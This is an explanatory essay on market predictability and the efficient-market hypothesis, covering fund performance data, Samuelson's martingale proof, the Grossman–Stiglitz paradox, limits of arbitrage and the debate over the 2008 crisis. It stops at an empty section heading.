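# Are Financial Markets Predictable? Efficient-Market Arguments and the Prediction of Complex Human-Built Systems

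## What it means to predict a market

Financial markets are the exchanges and dealer networks where people trade claims to future payments, such as company shares, government bonds and currencies. Economists have argued for more than a century over whether anyone can forecast market prices well enough to profit. The best-known answer is the efficient-market hypothesis (EMH), the claim that prices fully reflect a specified set of information, so that trading on it earns only a fair reward for risk. If markets are unpredictable, a wider question is whether other systems that people build are unpredictable too, and for the same reasons.

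The record of investment funds is discouraging. Morningstar (2026), which rates funds, compared 9,226 US funds holding about $29 trillion and found that most active funds, whose managers choose what to hold, lagged comparable passive funds, which track an index. Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026), in *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026*, found that 67% of active funds in large US companies trailed the S&P 500, an index of such companies, in the first half of 2026, after 79% did in 2025. In the same half-year, 38% of emerging-market funds and 74% of funds in mid-sized US companies trailed their indexes. Fewer than 1% of the active funds that held large, fast-growing US companies two decades ago have outperformed since, according to *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (InvestmentNews, 2026).

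These figures measure only whether managers chose well enough to cover their fees and trading costs. A manager can forecast correctly and still fail to cover them, and a market can be practically impossible to forecast in one respect and easy in another.

### What a share price is

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. According to the SEC (1999), the agency that regulates US securities markets, a share's owner can make money if its price rises or if the company pays out part of its profits as a dividend. The return is the price change plus any dividends, divided by the starting price. An investor who buys at $10, collects a 50-cent dividend and can sell at $12 a year later has earned a return of 25%.

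Buyers pay for what the share will bring in later, and later money is worth less than money now. The discount rate is the yearly return investors require for holding an asset, and it turns future payments into a present value. At 8% a year, $108 due in twelve months is worth $100 today. Riskier payments usually carry a higher rate. Add up all the dividends that investors expect, each discounted back to today, and the sum is what the share is worth to them. If dividends grow at a steady pace, the sum shrinks to a formula that Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, borrow from earlier work by Gordon:

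price = next year's dividend ÷ (discount rate − growth rate of dividends)

With a dividend of $1, a discount rate of 8% and dividend growth of 3%, a share's price is $20. If investors come to expect growth of 4%, the price rises by a quarter, to $25. It also rises to $25 if they still expect 3% growth but accept a return of 7%. A share price is therefore a forecast, because it depends on dividends that have not yet been paid. An observer who sees only the price cannot tell whether expected growth or the required return has changed.

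Most buyers plan to sell the share rather than collect dividends for ever. This makes no difference as long as the next buyer values the share in the same way. Tesfatsion (2024), in *Information, Bubbles, and the Efficient Markets Hypothesis*, shows how this reasoning can fail. If successive traders each expect the price to keep rising at least as fast as the discount rate, the price can stay above the value of the dividends even if all the traders are rational. Economists call this gap a bubble, and they call the dividends and the facts that bear on them the fundamentals.

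Volatility is the standard deviation of returns or price changes over a stated period, roughly how far a typical one lies from the average. *Predictability of Asset Returns and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Pesaran, 2010) reports a volatility of 1.39% for daily returns on S&P 500 futures (contracts that follow the index) between January 2000 and August 2009. An information set is everything that a person, or the market as a whole, knows at a given time. The public's information set includes past prices and published accounts, while a finance director's also includes the profit figure the company will announce next week.

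### Five things one might predict

Most people who ask whether the market is predictable want to know whether the price will be higher or lower next week. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Trendspotting in asset markets* (2013), its public account of that year's economics prize, held that nobody can forecast this over days or weeks, but that it is quite possible to foresee the broad course over three to five years. The evidence for the longer horizon is thinner, because even sixty years of data contain only a dozen separate five-year periods. *The Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia survey, stresses this weakness.

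The size of the next move is easier to predict than its direction, because large moves cluster. An analyst may have no idea whether shares will rise or fall tomorrow and still have good grounds for expecting a move of 3% rather than 0.3%. Pesaran split each daily return into its sign and its size. In the S&P 500 data, the correlation between one day's return and the next was about −0.07, and it was closer to zero before the financial crisis. For sizes alone, the correlation was 0.26 from one day to the next and 0.36 across two days, and it was still detectable after 120 trading days.

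Someone who foresees an event that moves prices, such as an election result, a central bank decision or an earnings figure, may still fail to predict how prices will respond. *When a Crystal Ball Isn't Enough to Make You Rich* (2024), by the investment firm Elm Wealth, reports an experiment in which 118 people, nearly all graduate students in finance or business, were given $50 each and the front page of the *Wall Street Journal* a day early, with market prices blacked out. They could bet on the S&P 500 and on 30-year US government bonds, on fifteen days between 2008 and 2022. They got the direction right on 51.5% of about 2,000 trades (48% for shares and 56% for bonds), and their average gain of 3.2% was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Five veteran traders who played the same game were right 63% of the time and all made money, though five hand-picked people and fifteen days are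 too few to show how general the skill is.

A simple example shows the students' trouble. Suppose a company announces that profits rose 10%. If buyers had already paid a price based on a 15% rise, the share price falls. The price responds to the gap between the event and what traders expected, and the front page reports only the event.

A crash forecast needs a date, or at least a window, because knowing that prices are high and will one day fall is of little use to anyone deciding what to hold this year. In the late 1990s US share prices were so high relative to dividends and earnings that standard formulas forecast extraordinarily low returns. As Campbell and Thompson recount, those returns did not arrive until the early 2000s. An investor who sold on the forecast was eventually right, but missed years of gains first. Crashes are also rare, so forecasting no crash every year is usually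 correct, and a serious method must do better than that.

Finally, one can predict the statistical pattern of returns without predicting any single return. Returns have fat tails, meaning that extreme days come far more often than they would under a bell curve. The worst day in Pesaran's S&P 500 data was a loss of 9.88%, about seven standard deviations, which a bell curve would produce less than once in a trillion trading days. Kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, is 3 for a bell curve; it was 14.3 in these data and 9.5 in the calmer years from 1994 to 1999. A risk manager could have said in 1999 that the next decade would bring some days far outside the bell curve, without identifying which days. Other regularities also last. In 2001 Rama Cont listed eleven statistical properties that returns seemed to share across markets, and *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock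 Markets* (2023) reports clear support for eight of them in recent within-day trading of US shares.

### Predictable, exploitable, and by whom

Calling something predictable means that some forecast beats a naive one. For returns the usual naive forecast is the past average. This is a harder opponent than it sounds, because shares have gained on average, so that "up" is the right guess more often than not and takes no skill. Out-of-sample R² measures the improvement. It is the share of variation that a forecast explains in data not used to build it, compared with simply forecasting the past average:

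out-of-sample R² = 1 − (sum of the forecast's squared errors ÷ sum of the past average's squared errors)

Take four months, with a past average of 1% a month, held fixed for simplicity.

| Month | Actual return | Forecast | Squared error, past average | Squared error, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4% | 1.5% | 9 | 6.25 |
| 2 | −3% | 0.5% | 16 | 12.25 |
| 3 | +2% | 0.5% | 1 | 2.25 |
| 4 | −1% | 1.5% | 4 | 6.25 |
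| Total | | | 30 | 27 |

The R² is 1 − 27/30, or 10%. The forecast leaned the wrong way in two of the four months but still beat the past average, because it leaned the right way in the two months with the largest surprises. If it had leaned the same way each month but four times as far (3%, −1%, −1%, 3%), the squared errors would have summed to 30 and the R² would have been zero. If it had leaned any further, the R² would have been negative, and the forecast would have done worse than the past average.

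R² values in practice are much smaller than 10%, but they can still matter. Campbell and Thompson forecast monthly US share returns from the ratio of ten-year average earnings to the current price, and got an out-of-sample R² of 0.43%. If returns followed a bell curve, a well-scaled forecast with this R² would correctly predict whether a month's return was above or below average about 52% of the time. Campbell and Thompson argue that the R² should be judged against the average reward for holding shares, which is also small relative to the monthly variation in returns. The monthly Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation, was 0.108 from 1871 to 2005, and its square is 1.2%. An investor who holds more shares when the forecast is high and fewer when it is low raises the average return above the risk-free rate by a fraction roughly equal to the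 R² divided by the squared Sharpe ratio, which is 0.43/1.2, or 36%. For a moderately cautious investor, this is about 1.7 percentage points a year. Part of the gain compensates for extra risk, the calculation ignores trading costs, and the data end in 2005.

By the same arithmetic, a monthly R² of 10%, if it lasted, would multiply that average return more than tenfold. Campbell and Thompson warn that such results are "too profitable to believe".

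A predictable return is exploitable only if the gain covers trading costs and compensates for the risk. Suppose a pattern adds 0.05% to a day's expected return, and buying and selling costs 0.10%. The pattern is real, but trading to capture it would cost more than it earns. Pesaran observes that markets in which trading is harder tend to be more predictable, as one would expect if patterns survive where they are expensive to use. Risk matters too. It is fair to forecast that shares will on average earn more than short-term government debt over long periods, but the extra return may be only what people demand for bearing losses in bad years. An excess return is therefore defined as the return above what an asset's risk would earn according to a stated model of risk, and it may vanish under a different model.

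Timmermann and Granger (2002), in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting*, point out that a test of market efficiency must be based on profits that someone could have made in real time. A researcher looking back over a century knows which patterns held, but investors at the time did not. In the early 1930s US shares were very cheap relative to earnings, which in hindsight pointed to high returns. Yet Campbell and Thompson found that a formula fitted only to the data available at the time got the relationship backwards and forecast that shares would do worse than risk-free assets.

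### Chance and ignorance

A forecaster's errors come partly from chance and partly from ignorance that a better-informed observer could remove. Psychologists call these aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Fox and Ulkumen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, illustrate them with the American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in 2011. President Obama did not know whether bin Laden was inside, and put the odds that he was at 55 to 45. The mission's success also depended on machinery and luck on the night, which no amount of intelligence could have settled. The most a forecaster can do about chance of this kind is learn the odds.

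Uncertainty due to chance can turn into uncertainty due to ignorance. Before someone draws a ball from an urn of 50 red and 50 black, its colour is a matter of chance. Once the ball is in a closed hand, the odds are the same, but the colour is a fact that someone could know. Company earnings change in a similar way. Midway through a quarter, some of the sales have yet to happen. After the quarter closes, the figure is in the accounts, and outsiders just don't know it yet. Elm Wealth describes a ring of traders who bought unpublished earnings announcements from hackers. They made a decent return until the authorities caught them, but even with the figures they were far from always right about the price.

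Investors disagree about what kind of uncertainty they face. According to *Investor Behavior Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, investors who see the stock market as more knowable are more likely to seek expert advice and respond more to available information when deciding whether to invest.

A forecaster may fail because the outcome was chance or because they lacked a fact that others had. In a market, a forecaster can also fail despite having the fact, because enough other people had it to have already moved the price. A weather forecast is just as useful when every other forecaster has made the same one, but a trader's forecast is worth nothing once the price reflects it. The efficient-market hypothesis starts from that difference.

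## The efficient-market hypothesis and why it makes price changes unforecastable

In 1900 the French mathematician Louis Bachelier submitted a thesis at the Sorbonne on the prices of speculative assets. His "fundamental principle" was that speculation is a fair game, in which the speculator's expected profit is zero. Every buyer needs a seller, and if both could see that a price was about to rise, the seller would hold out for more. Brown (2009), in *The Efficient Markets Hypothesis*, credits Bachelier with the first equations of Brownian motion, which describe a particle moving under constant random knocks. Economists overlooked the thesis for about sixty years.

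In 1953 the British statistician Maurice Kendall examined weekly changes in 19 indices of British industrial shares and in the prices of cotton in New York and wheat in Chicago. One week's change was almost no help in forecasting the next. Kendall compared the process to a "Demon of Chance" who drew a random number every week and added it to the price. He expected economists to reject this account, which seemed to leave no part for the people whose decisions set prices. Fama (1970) gave the efficient-market hypothesis its standard form in the review *Efficient Capital Markets*, which described this early work as results "in search of a rigorous theory".

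### How competition removes patterns

The simplest explanation for the randomness Kendall found in price changes is that news arrives at random and prices follow it. Fama (1965), in *The Behavior of Stock-Market Prices*, thought this assumed too much, because good news about a company may tend to follow good news, and investors may copy one another. If prices merely followed these patterns, a rise today would be a reason to expect another tomorrow.

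Fama argued that traders who notice a pattern in prices remove it by trading on it. Suppose an announcement makes a company's $50 shares worth $60, and that in such cases the price usually rises to $56 that day and to $60 over the next week. Anyone who buys at $56 makes about $4 a share. Once enough traders have learned this, they buy as soon as the news is out, and the price reaches about $60 the same day. The price will still be somewhat wrong, because nobody knows the exact value. But it will be too high as often as too low, and traders cannot profit from the error without knowing its direction.

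Making price changes unforecastable depends more on how much money informed traders have than on how many of them there are, and Fama suggested that one well-informed and well-funded specialist in each share might be enough. Skilled chart readers, who look for patterns in past prices, eliminate those patterns by trading on them, which leaves them nothing more to find. People who are unusually good at anticipating news can go on earning more than others because new information keeps arriving. But their trades put what they know into the price, so the average investor gains nothing by repeating their research and may as well pick shares at random from those of suitable risk.

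### Samuelson's proof

Competition gives a reason to expect unforecastable prices, but it does not show exactly what follows if prices reflect what people know. The American economist Paul Samuelson worked that out in 1965 in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (Samuelson, reprinted 2015). His argument is easiest to follow for a futures contract, an agreement to buy something, such as a bushel of wheat, on a fixed date at a price agreed now. The buyer pays nothing in advance, so interest does not affect the argument.

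Let X be the price of wheat on the delivery date, which nobody yet knows. Let I₀ be the market's information set today and I₁ its information set tomorrow. The proof has one economic assumption, that the futures price always equals the expected value of X given what the market knows at the time:

P₀ = E[X | I₀] today, and P₁ = E[X | I₁] tomorrow

The market does not forget, so I₁ contains everything in I₀ plus the day's news. The law of iterated expectations then applies:

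E[ E[X | I₁] | I₀ ] = E[X | I₀]

In words, today's best forecast of tomorrow's best forecast is today's best forecast. The law is a fact about averages. Tomorrow's news sorts all the ways the harvest might go into groups, and each group has its own average price. The average of those group averages, weighted by how likely each group is, must equal the overall average. Putting the prices back in gives

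E[P₁ | I₀] = P₀, and so E[P₁ − P₀ | I₀] = 0

The expected price change is zero, so the price is a martingale, a series whose expected next value equals its present value. Similarly, someone who is sure they will be more optimistic tomorrow has a reason to be more optimistic now.

Shares cost money today, so their buyers require a return for waiting and for bearing risk. Suppose a claim will pay an expected $121 in two years and investors require 10% a year. It is worth $100 now and will be worth $110 on average in a year. The expected rise equals the 10% discount rate, so after discounting ($110 ÷ 1.10 = $100) the expected change is zero again. Samuelson made the same extension, from a zero expected gain to a constant average percentage gain.

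The proof does not require wheat harvests to be random. They may follow the seasons, and droughts may last for years. The price still has no forecastable drift beyond the required return, because the market has already allowed for both. The proof cannot show that its assumption holds in any actual market. Showing that requires evidence, along with an argument like Fama's about competing traders.

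### A coin with an unknown bias

For a numerical example, suppose that before the first flip, a coin's chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The chance of n heads in a row is then 1/(n + 1). Nine heads have a chance of 1/10 and ten heads a chance of 1/11, so after nine heads the chance of another is (1/11) ÷ (1/10), or 10/11. The chance of heads on the eleventh flip is also 10/11 as long as nobody has seen the tenth.

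Suppose traders can buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if the eleventh flip is heads. After nine heads it is worth 10/11 of a dollar, or 90.9 cents, and the tenth flip changes its value.

| Tenth flip | Chance | New price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 10/11 | 11/12 (91.7 cents) | up 0.8 cents |
| Tails | 1/11 | 10/12 (83.3 cents) | down 7.6 cents |

The average new price, weighted by the chances, is (10/11 × 11/12) + (1/11 × 10/12) = 120/132 = 10/11, the same as the current price. The direction of the price is predictable, since the coin will land heads and the price will rise ten times out of eleven. But the average change is zero because the rare fall is ten times as large as the usual rise, so a trader who buys before every such flip will win most of the bets but make no money on average.

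That holds only for people who know nothing about the coin beyond the flips they have seen. Suppose an engineer examines the coin and finds that it lands heads 95% of the time. To the engineer the contract is worth 95 cents, so it is underpriced, and its expected price after the tenth flip is 91.25 cents, about a third of a cent above today's. The price is therefore a martingale relative to the public's information set but not relative to the engineer's.

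### Three information sets

Whether price changes can be forecast depends on what information the forecaster uses, so the efficient-market hypothesis is a family of claims. Fama sorted tests of the hypothesis into three forms, building on a distinction that the statistician Harry Roberts had suggested.

| Form | Information that prices fully reflect | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Past prices | A rule that uses only price charts and earns an excess return |
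| Semi-strong | All public information, such as published accounts and announcements | An excess return from buying after good news is public |
| Strong | All information, including what only a few people know | An excess return for a finance director who trades on next week's profit figure |

If the strong form holds, so do the other two, because someone who knows less cannot reliably forecast what a better-informed person cannot. The reverse is not true, since a market may take full account of past prices and still be slow to absorb published accounts. Fama saw the idea that prices reflect all information as an extreme benchmark that nobody should expect to be literally true. He used the three forms to find the level of information at which it breaks down. In 1970 he saw no important evidence against the weak and semi-strong forms and only limited evidence against the strong form. Brown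 notes that later studies of insider trading generally found that insiders earn positive returns, which is evidence against the strong form.

Fama also listed conditions that would guarantee efficiency: trading costs nothing, information is free to all, and everyone agrees on what the information means for prices. No real market meets them, but a market can be efficient without them. High trading costs, for example, may reduce the number of trades without making prices reflect any less information. Disagreement among investors doesn't make a market inefficient either, unless some of them consistently make better judgments than those reflected in market prices.

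### Random walks, martingales and excess returns

A random walk is a much stronger condition than the efficient-market hypothesis, though many people equate the two. Brown thinks that Burton Malkiel's popular 1973 book, *A Random Walk Down Wall Street*, entrenched this confusion. A random walk requires every price change to be independent of all earlier ones and to come from the same distribution. Past changes can then be used to estimate how large changes usually are, but their order doesn't help with forecasting.

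A martingale requires only that the expected change be zero. The clustering of large moves therefore rules out a random walk but is consistent with efficiency, as long as the direction of the next move stays unpredictable. Fama suggested that large moves may cluster because traders cannot immediately judge important news precisely, so the first price reaction may be too large or too small.

The efficient-market hypothesis requires only that trading on the stated information earn no excess return, which is a weaker condition than prices following a martingale. Share prices are not strictly a martingale, since investors would not hold shares without expecting a gain. The expected gain may also change over time. If investors demand 10% a year in a recession and 5% in a boom, a forecast that shares will return more after a recession than after a boom will be right on average. Investors who act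 on it earn no excess return, because the higher gain is what investors require for holding shares at a frightening time.

Researchers often test for patterns by measuring the correlation between one return and the next, but this can miss some patterns, as an example from Fama shows. Every value in his series is +1 or −1. The first two values are independent coin tosses, and the third is their product. No pair of values is correlated, yet anyone who has seen the first two knows the third. Conversely, a pattern can be perfectly regular but too small to cover trading costs. Fama imagined a share whose price rises by a tiny amount one day and falls by the same amount the next.

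### An error in prices or a reward for risk

Measuring an excess return requires a model of the return investors require for bearing risk, and Fama conceded that the phrase "fully reflect" cannot be tested without one. Every test of market efficiency therefore also tests a model of required returns, and a failed test may mean either that the market is inefficient or that the model is wrong. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem.

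Suppose that shares with low prices relative to the book value of the company's assets have returned 11% a year, when the standard model of risk predicts 8%. Two explanations fit these returns. Investors may shun dull companies and price them too low, so that buyers earn the extra 3% from other people's mistake. Or such companies may be the most likely to fail in a deep recession, when investors can least afford the loss, so that the extra 3% compensates investors for a risk the model leaves out. Brown recounts that economists divided along these lines in the 1990s. Eugene Fama and Kenneth French argued that such patterns reward a risk that the usual measures miss, while Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued that investors were mistaking good companies for good investments.

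Berk (2007), in *A Critique of the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, argues that even a perfectly rational market would show momentum, the tendency of past winners to keep outperforming, because some shares are consistently riskier than others. If risky shares return 12% a year on average and safe ones 4%, last year's winners will include more than their share of risky companies, and will on average win again. Finding momentum therefore doesn't prove that investors are making mistakes, and Berk thinks it would be stranger not to find it.

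Berk also argues that the usual tests cannot test the hypothesis at all, because they check only whether a model predicts average returns, and nobody can observe what investors expected. Berk's example is a market in which each period's return is exactly the reverse of the last. A model that set the required return at minus the previous return would fit perfectly, though nobody would call the market efficient. The example proves less than Berk claims. Nobody would accept that model, because no account of risk could make the reward for holding a share change sign every period. Tests of efficiency do depend on judgement about which rewards for risk are believable, but that judgement can still rule out some models.

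Slow price adjustment is easier to distinguish from a reward for risk over short periods than over long ones. A required return of 25% a year is less than 0.1% per trading day, and Fama considered changes in required returns trivial compared with other share price movements over a day, a week or a month. If a share jumps on an announcement and then reliably drifts up another 5% within a week, slow adjustment is a much better explanation than risk. Over five years, rewards for risk can add up to large sums, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

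### What the hypothesis leaves open

An efficient price can be badly wrong in hindsight. The coin contract's price of 90.9 cents was the best estimate given the evidence, but the contract will pay either a dollar or nothing, so the price will turn out to be off by either 9.1 or 90.9 cents. Fama also stressed that prices need not match a company's underlying value even at the time, because people disagree about what that value is.

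The hypothesis also does not require every trader to be rational. Irrational purchases and sales may cancel out, and where they do not, the hypothesis needs only enough skilled traders with enough money to take the other side.

The hypothesis also does not imply that the future is random in itself. Unlike a lottery draw, which nobody has any means of predicting, share prices would be unpredictable if the hypothesis holds because many capable people are trying to predict them and each successful prediction moves the price.

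*Markets are Anti-Inductive* (Yudkowsky, 2009) contrasts markets with systems where induction works. Induction means expecting a pattern to continue because it has continued so far, which works well for sunrises. In a market, when enough people expect a pattern to continue, their trades remove it. One reader gave the example of a share priced at $10. A buyer who is sure the price will go much higher has to find a seller who disagrees, and if everyone expected $30, the share would already cost about $30.

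Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with a coin that had landed heads nine times. The commenter behemoth objected that the market's beliefs cannot change a coin's bias, and said the $1 contract was the correct comparison because events can be predictable even though prices are not. Yudkowsky replied that the coin was a humorous exaggeration, meant to show what the world would be like if physical things behaved like prices.

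The objection is sound, and it limits the slogan. Harvests, profits and elections can follow patterns that everyone knows about, but competition removes the gain from trading on them. "Anti-inductive" also suggests that a run of price rises makes a fall more likely, but another commenter, John Maxwell, found no good argument for that. If it were true, traders would exploit the pattern until it disappeared.

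Unlike coin flips, though, some events are affected by the people betting on them. In the same discussion, Vilhelm S. argued that if mortgage defaults by different borrowers really were unconnected, investors noticing this would not connect them. Another reader, Cyan, answered that companies that lose money on mortgage investments employ people with mortgages of their own, so losses on some mortgages can lead to defaults on others.

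### The hundred-dollar bill

Berk tells his introductory classes an old joke that illustrates the argument against looking for bargains. A student sees a $100 bill on the pavement, and a finance professor says not to bother picking it up, because if it were real someone would already have taken it. Berk then asks who has found $100 in the street. In a class of about a hundred, one or two students usually raise their hands.

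People pick up bills they find on the ground, so looking for them is rarely worthwhile. But the professor is wrong to infer that the bill in front of him is fake, because someone has to be the first to find a real one. Similarly, if nobody could profit from finding out what a share is worth, nobody would pay to find out, a problem that Brown traces to Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz. Competition makes easy profits rare and brief, but investors who are early, well informed or lucky can still earn some of them.

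Berk complains that economists have spent half a century showing how hard it is to find profitable opportunities and almost no effort studying the people who find them. Berk attributes this partly to the hypothesis allowing people to differ in what they know but not in how well they think, so that only private information can give an advantage. This criticism fits some formal versions of the hypothesis better than Fama's original argument, which relied on some traders being better than others at working out what news meant. Berk adds that anyone who finds a reliable way to make money will keep it secret, since publishing it would end it, so published research will tend to show fewer opportunities than there are. When researchers find a rule that would have made money in the past, they cannot easily tell whether it was a real opportunity or a coincidence in old data.

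### The blame for 2008

In 2007 and 2008, US house prices fell, and banks and funds that had borrowed heavily to hold mortgage investments failed or needed rescue. Several commentators blamed the efficient-market hypothesis. *Efficient Market Theory and the Crisis* (Siegel, 2009) reports that the financial journalist Roger Lowenstein hoped the recession would "drive a stake through the heart" of the hypothesis. The fund manager Jeremy Grantham wrote that financial leaders had underestimated the danger of a bursting bubble because they believed the hypothesis. Kevin Rudd, then prime minister of Australia, argued that it had provided the excuse for not regulating. By its logic, prices are the best possible estimate of value, so bubbles are improbable and governments have no reason to prevent them.

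Siegel, an economist, answered that an academic hypothesis was not to blame for the mistakes of the agencies that rated mortgage investments or for the excessive borrowing of financial firms. Brown argued that if the hypothesis is true, nobody could have foreseen the collapse, so the failure to foresee it is not evidence against the theory. Brown also argued that few practitioners believed the hypothesis. Hedge funds borrowed to bet on short-term trends, and banks took ordinary market risk and mistook the reward for skill. People who believed that excess returns are nearly impossible to get would not have borrowed so much to pursue them. Brown added that none of the US share funds run by Grantham's firm beat the S&P 500 by a positive risk-adjusted margin between August 2007 and May 2009.

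Brown has the better argument about investors, because heavy borrowing to beat the market is hard to reconcile with a belief that nobody can beat it. Grantham offers little more than an impression of what financial leaders were thinking. Rudd's charge about regulators is harder to dismiss. Brown replies that the hypothesis does not imply that prices are right, and gives no guidance on bubbles either way. But Fama originally claimed more than this. He argued that enough skilled traders might prevent bubbles from ever occurring, and that their presence would make prices the best available estimates of value. Regulators who took comfort from the hypothesis therefore had some basis for it in Fama's own argument.

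The dispute confuses mispricing with the opportunity to profit from it. A price may be far too high even when nobody has a reliable way to make money from the error. Malkiel observed in 2003, in a passage that Brown cites, that many sharp-eyed analysts followed the internet bubble of the late 1990s and had great difficulty profiting from it. Brown also warns against hindsight. People identify a bubble by its collapse, so prices must have risen beforehand, and the rise looks far more predictable afterwards than it did at the time.

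Even unforecastable prices would not have excused the regulators. A bank that has borrowed $30 for every $1 of its owners' money is insolvent once its assets lose a little over 3% of their value. One can work that out without knowing when house prices will fall, just as one can know that the coin will probably land heads without forecasting the price of the coin contract.

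## Why no market can be perfectly efficient

Fama's argument relies on traders who look for wrong prices and trade until those prices are right, but traders do this only if they expect to profit. Research costs money, a bet against a wrong price requires enough capital to hold the position until the price corrects, and some patterns may take too long to compute. Some pricing errors therefore remain.

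### Paying to know

Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, modelled a market in which traders can pay to learn something. People divide their money between a safe asset and a risky one, whose payoff has two parts:

payoff = θ + ε

Any trader can pay a cost c to learn θ (theta), which might be the state of a company's order book, but nobody can learn ε (epsilon), which is luck. The traders differ only in whether they choose to pay.

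Informed traders buy more when θ is high, and their buying raises the price. Uninformed traders see only the price, but they know from experience how prices and payoffs are related, so they take a high price as a sign that θ is high. If nothing else moved the price, they could work out θ exactly without paying for information. Grossman and Stiglitz therefore added noise by letting the supply of the risky asset vary at random, by an amount the uninformed cannot see. A low price may then mean that θ is low, or only that a lot of the asset is for sale, for example because heirs are selling shares to buy a house.

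The more traders pay, the more of θ shows up in the price, and the less a payer gains over someone who just watches the price. People switch until both groups are equally well off after counting the cost. That happens when

variance of the payoff given only the price ÷ variance of the payoff given θ = e^(2ac)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and here it measures how uncertain the payoff still is. The letter a stands for how strongly traders dislike risk, and e is about 2.718.

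Suppose θ and ε each have a variance of 1, and a times c is 0.05. The right-hand side is then 1.105. Someone who knows θ still faces a variance of 1 from ε, so someone who sees only the price must face a variance of 1.105. The extra 0.105 comes from the part of θ that the price doesn't reveal, so the price reveals 89.5% of the variance in θ. If the cost doubles, the price reveals only about 78%. As long as information costs anything, the ratio is above 1 and the price doesn't fully reveal θ.

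The formula does not include the amount of noise. If the random swings in supply double in size, the price at first reveals less about θ, so research becomes more valuable. The share of traders who pay for it then doubles, and the price ends up exactly as informative as before, provided some traders still choose not to pay.

Without noise, the market has no stable state. If anyone pays, the price reveals θ exactly, so each payer would do better to stop paying and look at the price. But if nobody pays, the price reveals nothing, and paying is worthwhile unless the cost is very high. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that prices can only partly reflect what informed traders know, because otherwise those traders would earn nothing for their research. They called the result an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

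Grossman and Stiglitz showed that prices cannot fully reflect information that people have to pay for, whereas Fama had thought that a market could be efficient even if information was not free. They wanted to "redefine the Efficient Markets notion, not destroy it". In their model, the price reveals nearly everything when information is very cheap or very precise. But trading nearly stops in those conditions, because people who hold the same beliefs have little reason to trade.

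Informed traders in the model earn more than others only before research costs, so the paradox is consistent with the poor record of active funds after fees.

In 2015 the economist Robert Shiller gave the name "financial singularity" to an imagined time when computers have priced every asset correctly. In *What is the financial singularity, and will it ever happen?*, he raised the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox as a long-recognised difficulty with such a market, but found it less compelling if computers make all the decisions, since a tiny excess return would be enough to keep them running. This fits the formula, in which cheaper computing would shrink the gap without closing it. Computers may also have trouble learning to trade. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) examines a learning friction that can undermine algorithmic trading and make the stock market work less well.

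Shiller mainly objected that real markets are nowhere near the singularity, because popular stories move prices and everyone else has to take into account the people who believe them. He pointed to the plunge in Chinese shares that year, when news reports showed crowds of people trading on hunch and superstition. Shiller expected human judgement to drive markets "for the rest of our lives and beyond", but the example doesn't support so strong a claim. A computer that recognised a false story could bet against it, and would move the price if it had enough money. However, it might not be able to hold the bet for long enough.

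### Being right and running out of money

Arbitrage means buying something in one market and selling the same thing, or nearly the same thing, at a higher price in another. In textbooks, it requires no capital and carries no risk. In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) imagined two identical futures contracts on German government bonds, trading at DM240,000 in London and DM245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt must deposit DM3,000 with the London exchange and DM3,500 with the Frankfurt exchange. If both prices move to DM242,500, the trader makes DM2,500 on each contract.

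Suppose instead that the Frankfurt price first rises to DM250,000 while the London price stays where it is. The Frankfurt exchange now demands DM5,000 to cover the loss. A trader who started with DM10,000 has only DM3,500 left after the deposits, so the trader has to close both positions and lose DM5,000, half the starting money. The trader's forecast was still correct, because the two prices must meet by the delivery date, and a trader with another DM1,500 could have waited and made DM5,000.

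The problem gets worse when traders manage other people's money, as professionals usually do. Customers rarely understand a manager's strategy, so they judge by results. When a mispricing grows, they see only a loss, and some withdraw their money. Shleifer and Vishny model this with an asset worth 1. Pessimistic traders alone would push its price down to 0.70, but fund managers who know its value spend all their 0.20 on it, which raises the price to 0.90 before the pessimism deepens.

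| | At first | After pessimism deepens |
|---|---|---|
| Price without the managers | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Managers' funds | 0.200 | 0.164 |
| Actual price | 0.900 | 0.764 |
| Managers' holding, as a share of the asset | 22.2% | 21.4% |
| Gain from buying now and waiting | 11% | 31% |

The managers lose about 15% of their funds to the fall in price and another 3% to withdrawals, and they end up selling some of the asset just when it is the best bargain. If they could have topped their funds back up to 0.20, the price would have fallen only to 0.80. The fear of having to sell at a low price also lowers the price in advance. If the managers think there is a 50% chance that the pessimism will deepen, they keep some cash in reserve, and the price starts at 0.874 instead of 0.90.

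Shleifer and Vishny saw something similar in American bank shares in 1990 and 1991. Investors who specialise in cheap shares bought heavily as prices fell, but prices kept falling, and many of these investors lost most of the money they managed and had to sell. Bank shares then did very well, but many of the funds had already gone.

This account offers a third explanation for patterns that look like free money, besides investors' mistakes and a reward for risk. Shares with low prices relative to book value had beaten the S&P 500 over one year only about 60% of the time, though much more reliably over five. A manager whose customers will leave after two bad years may sensibly avoid a bet with those odds. Other investors' mistakes could cause the mispricing, and the bet's volatility could keep others from correcting it.

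Some funds are less exposed because they bar withdrawals for a year or more, and a trader whose money is untouched could step in when others have to sell. Shleifer and Vishny replied that customers dislike having their money locked up, and that outsiders seldom have the knowledge or reputation to take over a specialist's trades. Traders with little capital have also found a way around the limits. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* describes investors who spend heavily on investigating overvalued companies, bet that the price will fall, and then publish their evidence so that others sell too. This works best when other people can check the evidence, as with false accounts. It helps much less if a trader thinks the whole market is too high.

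### Patterns that take too long to find

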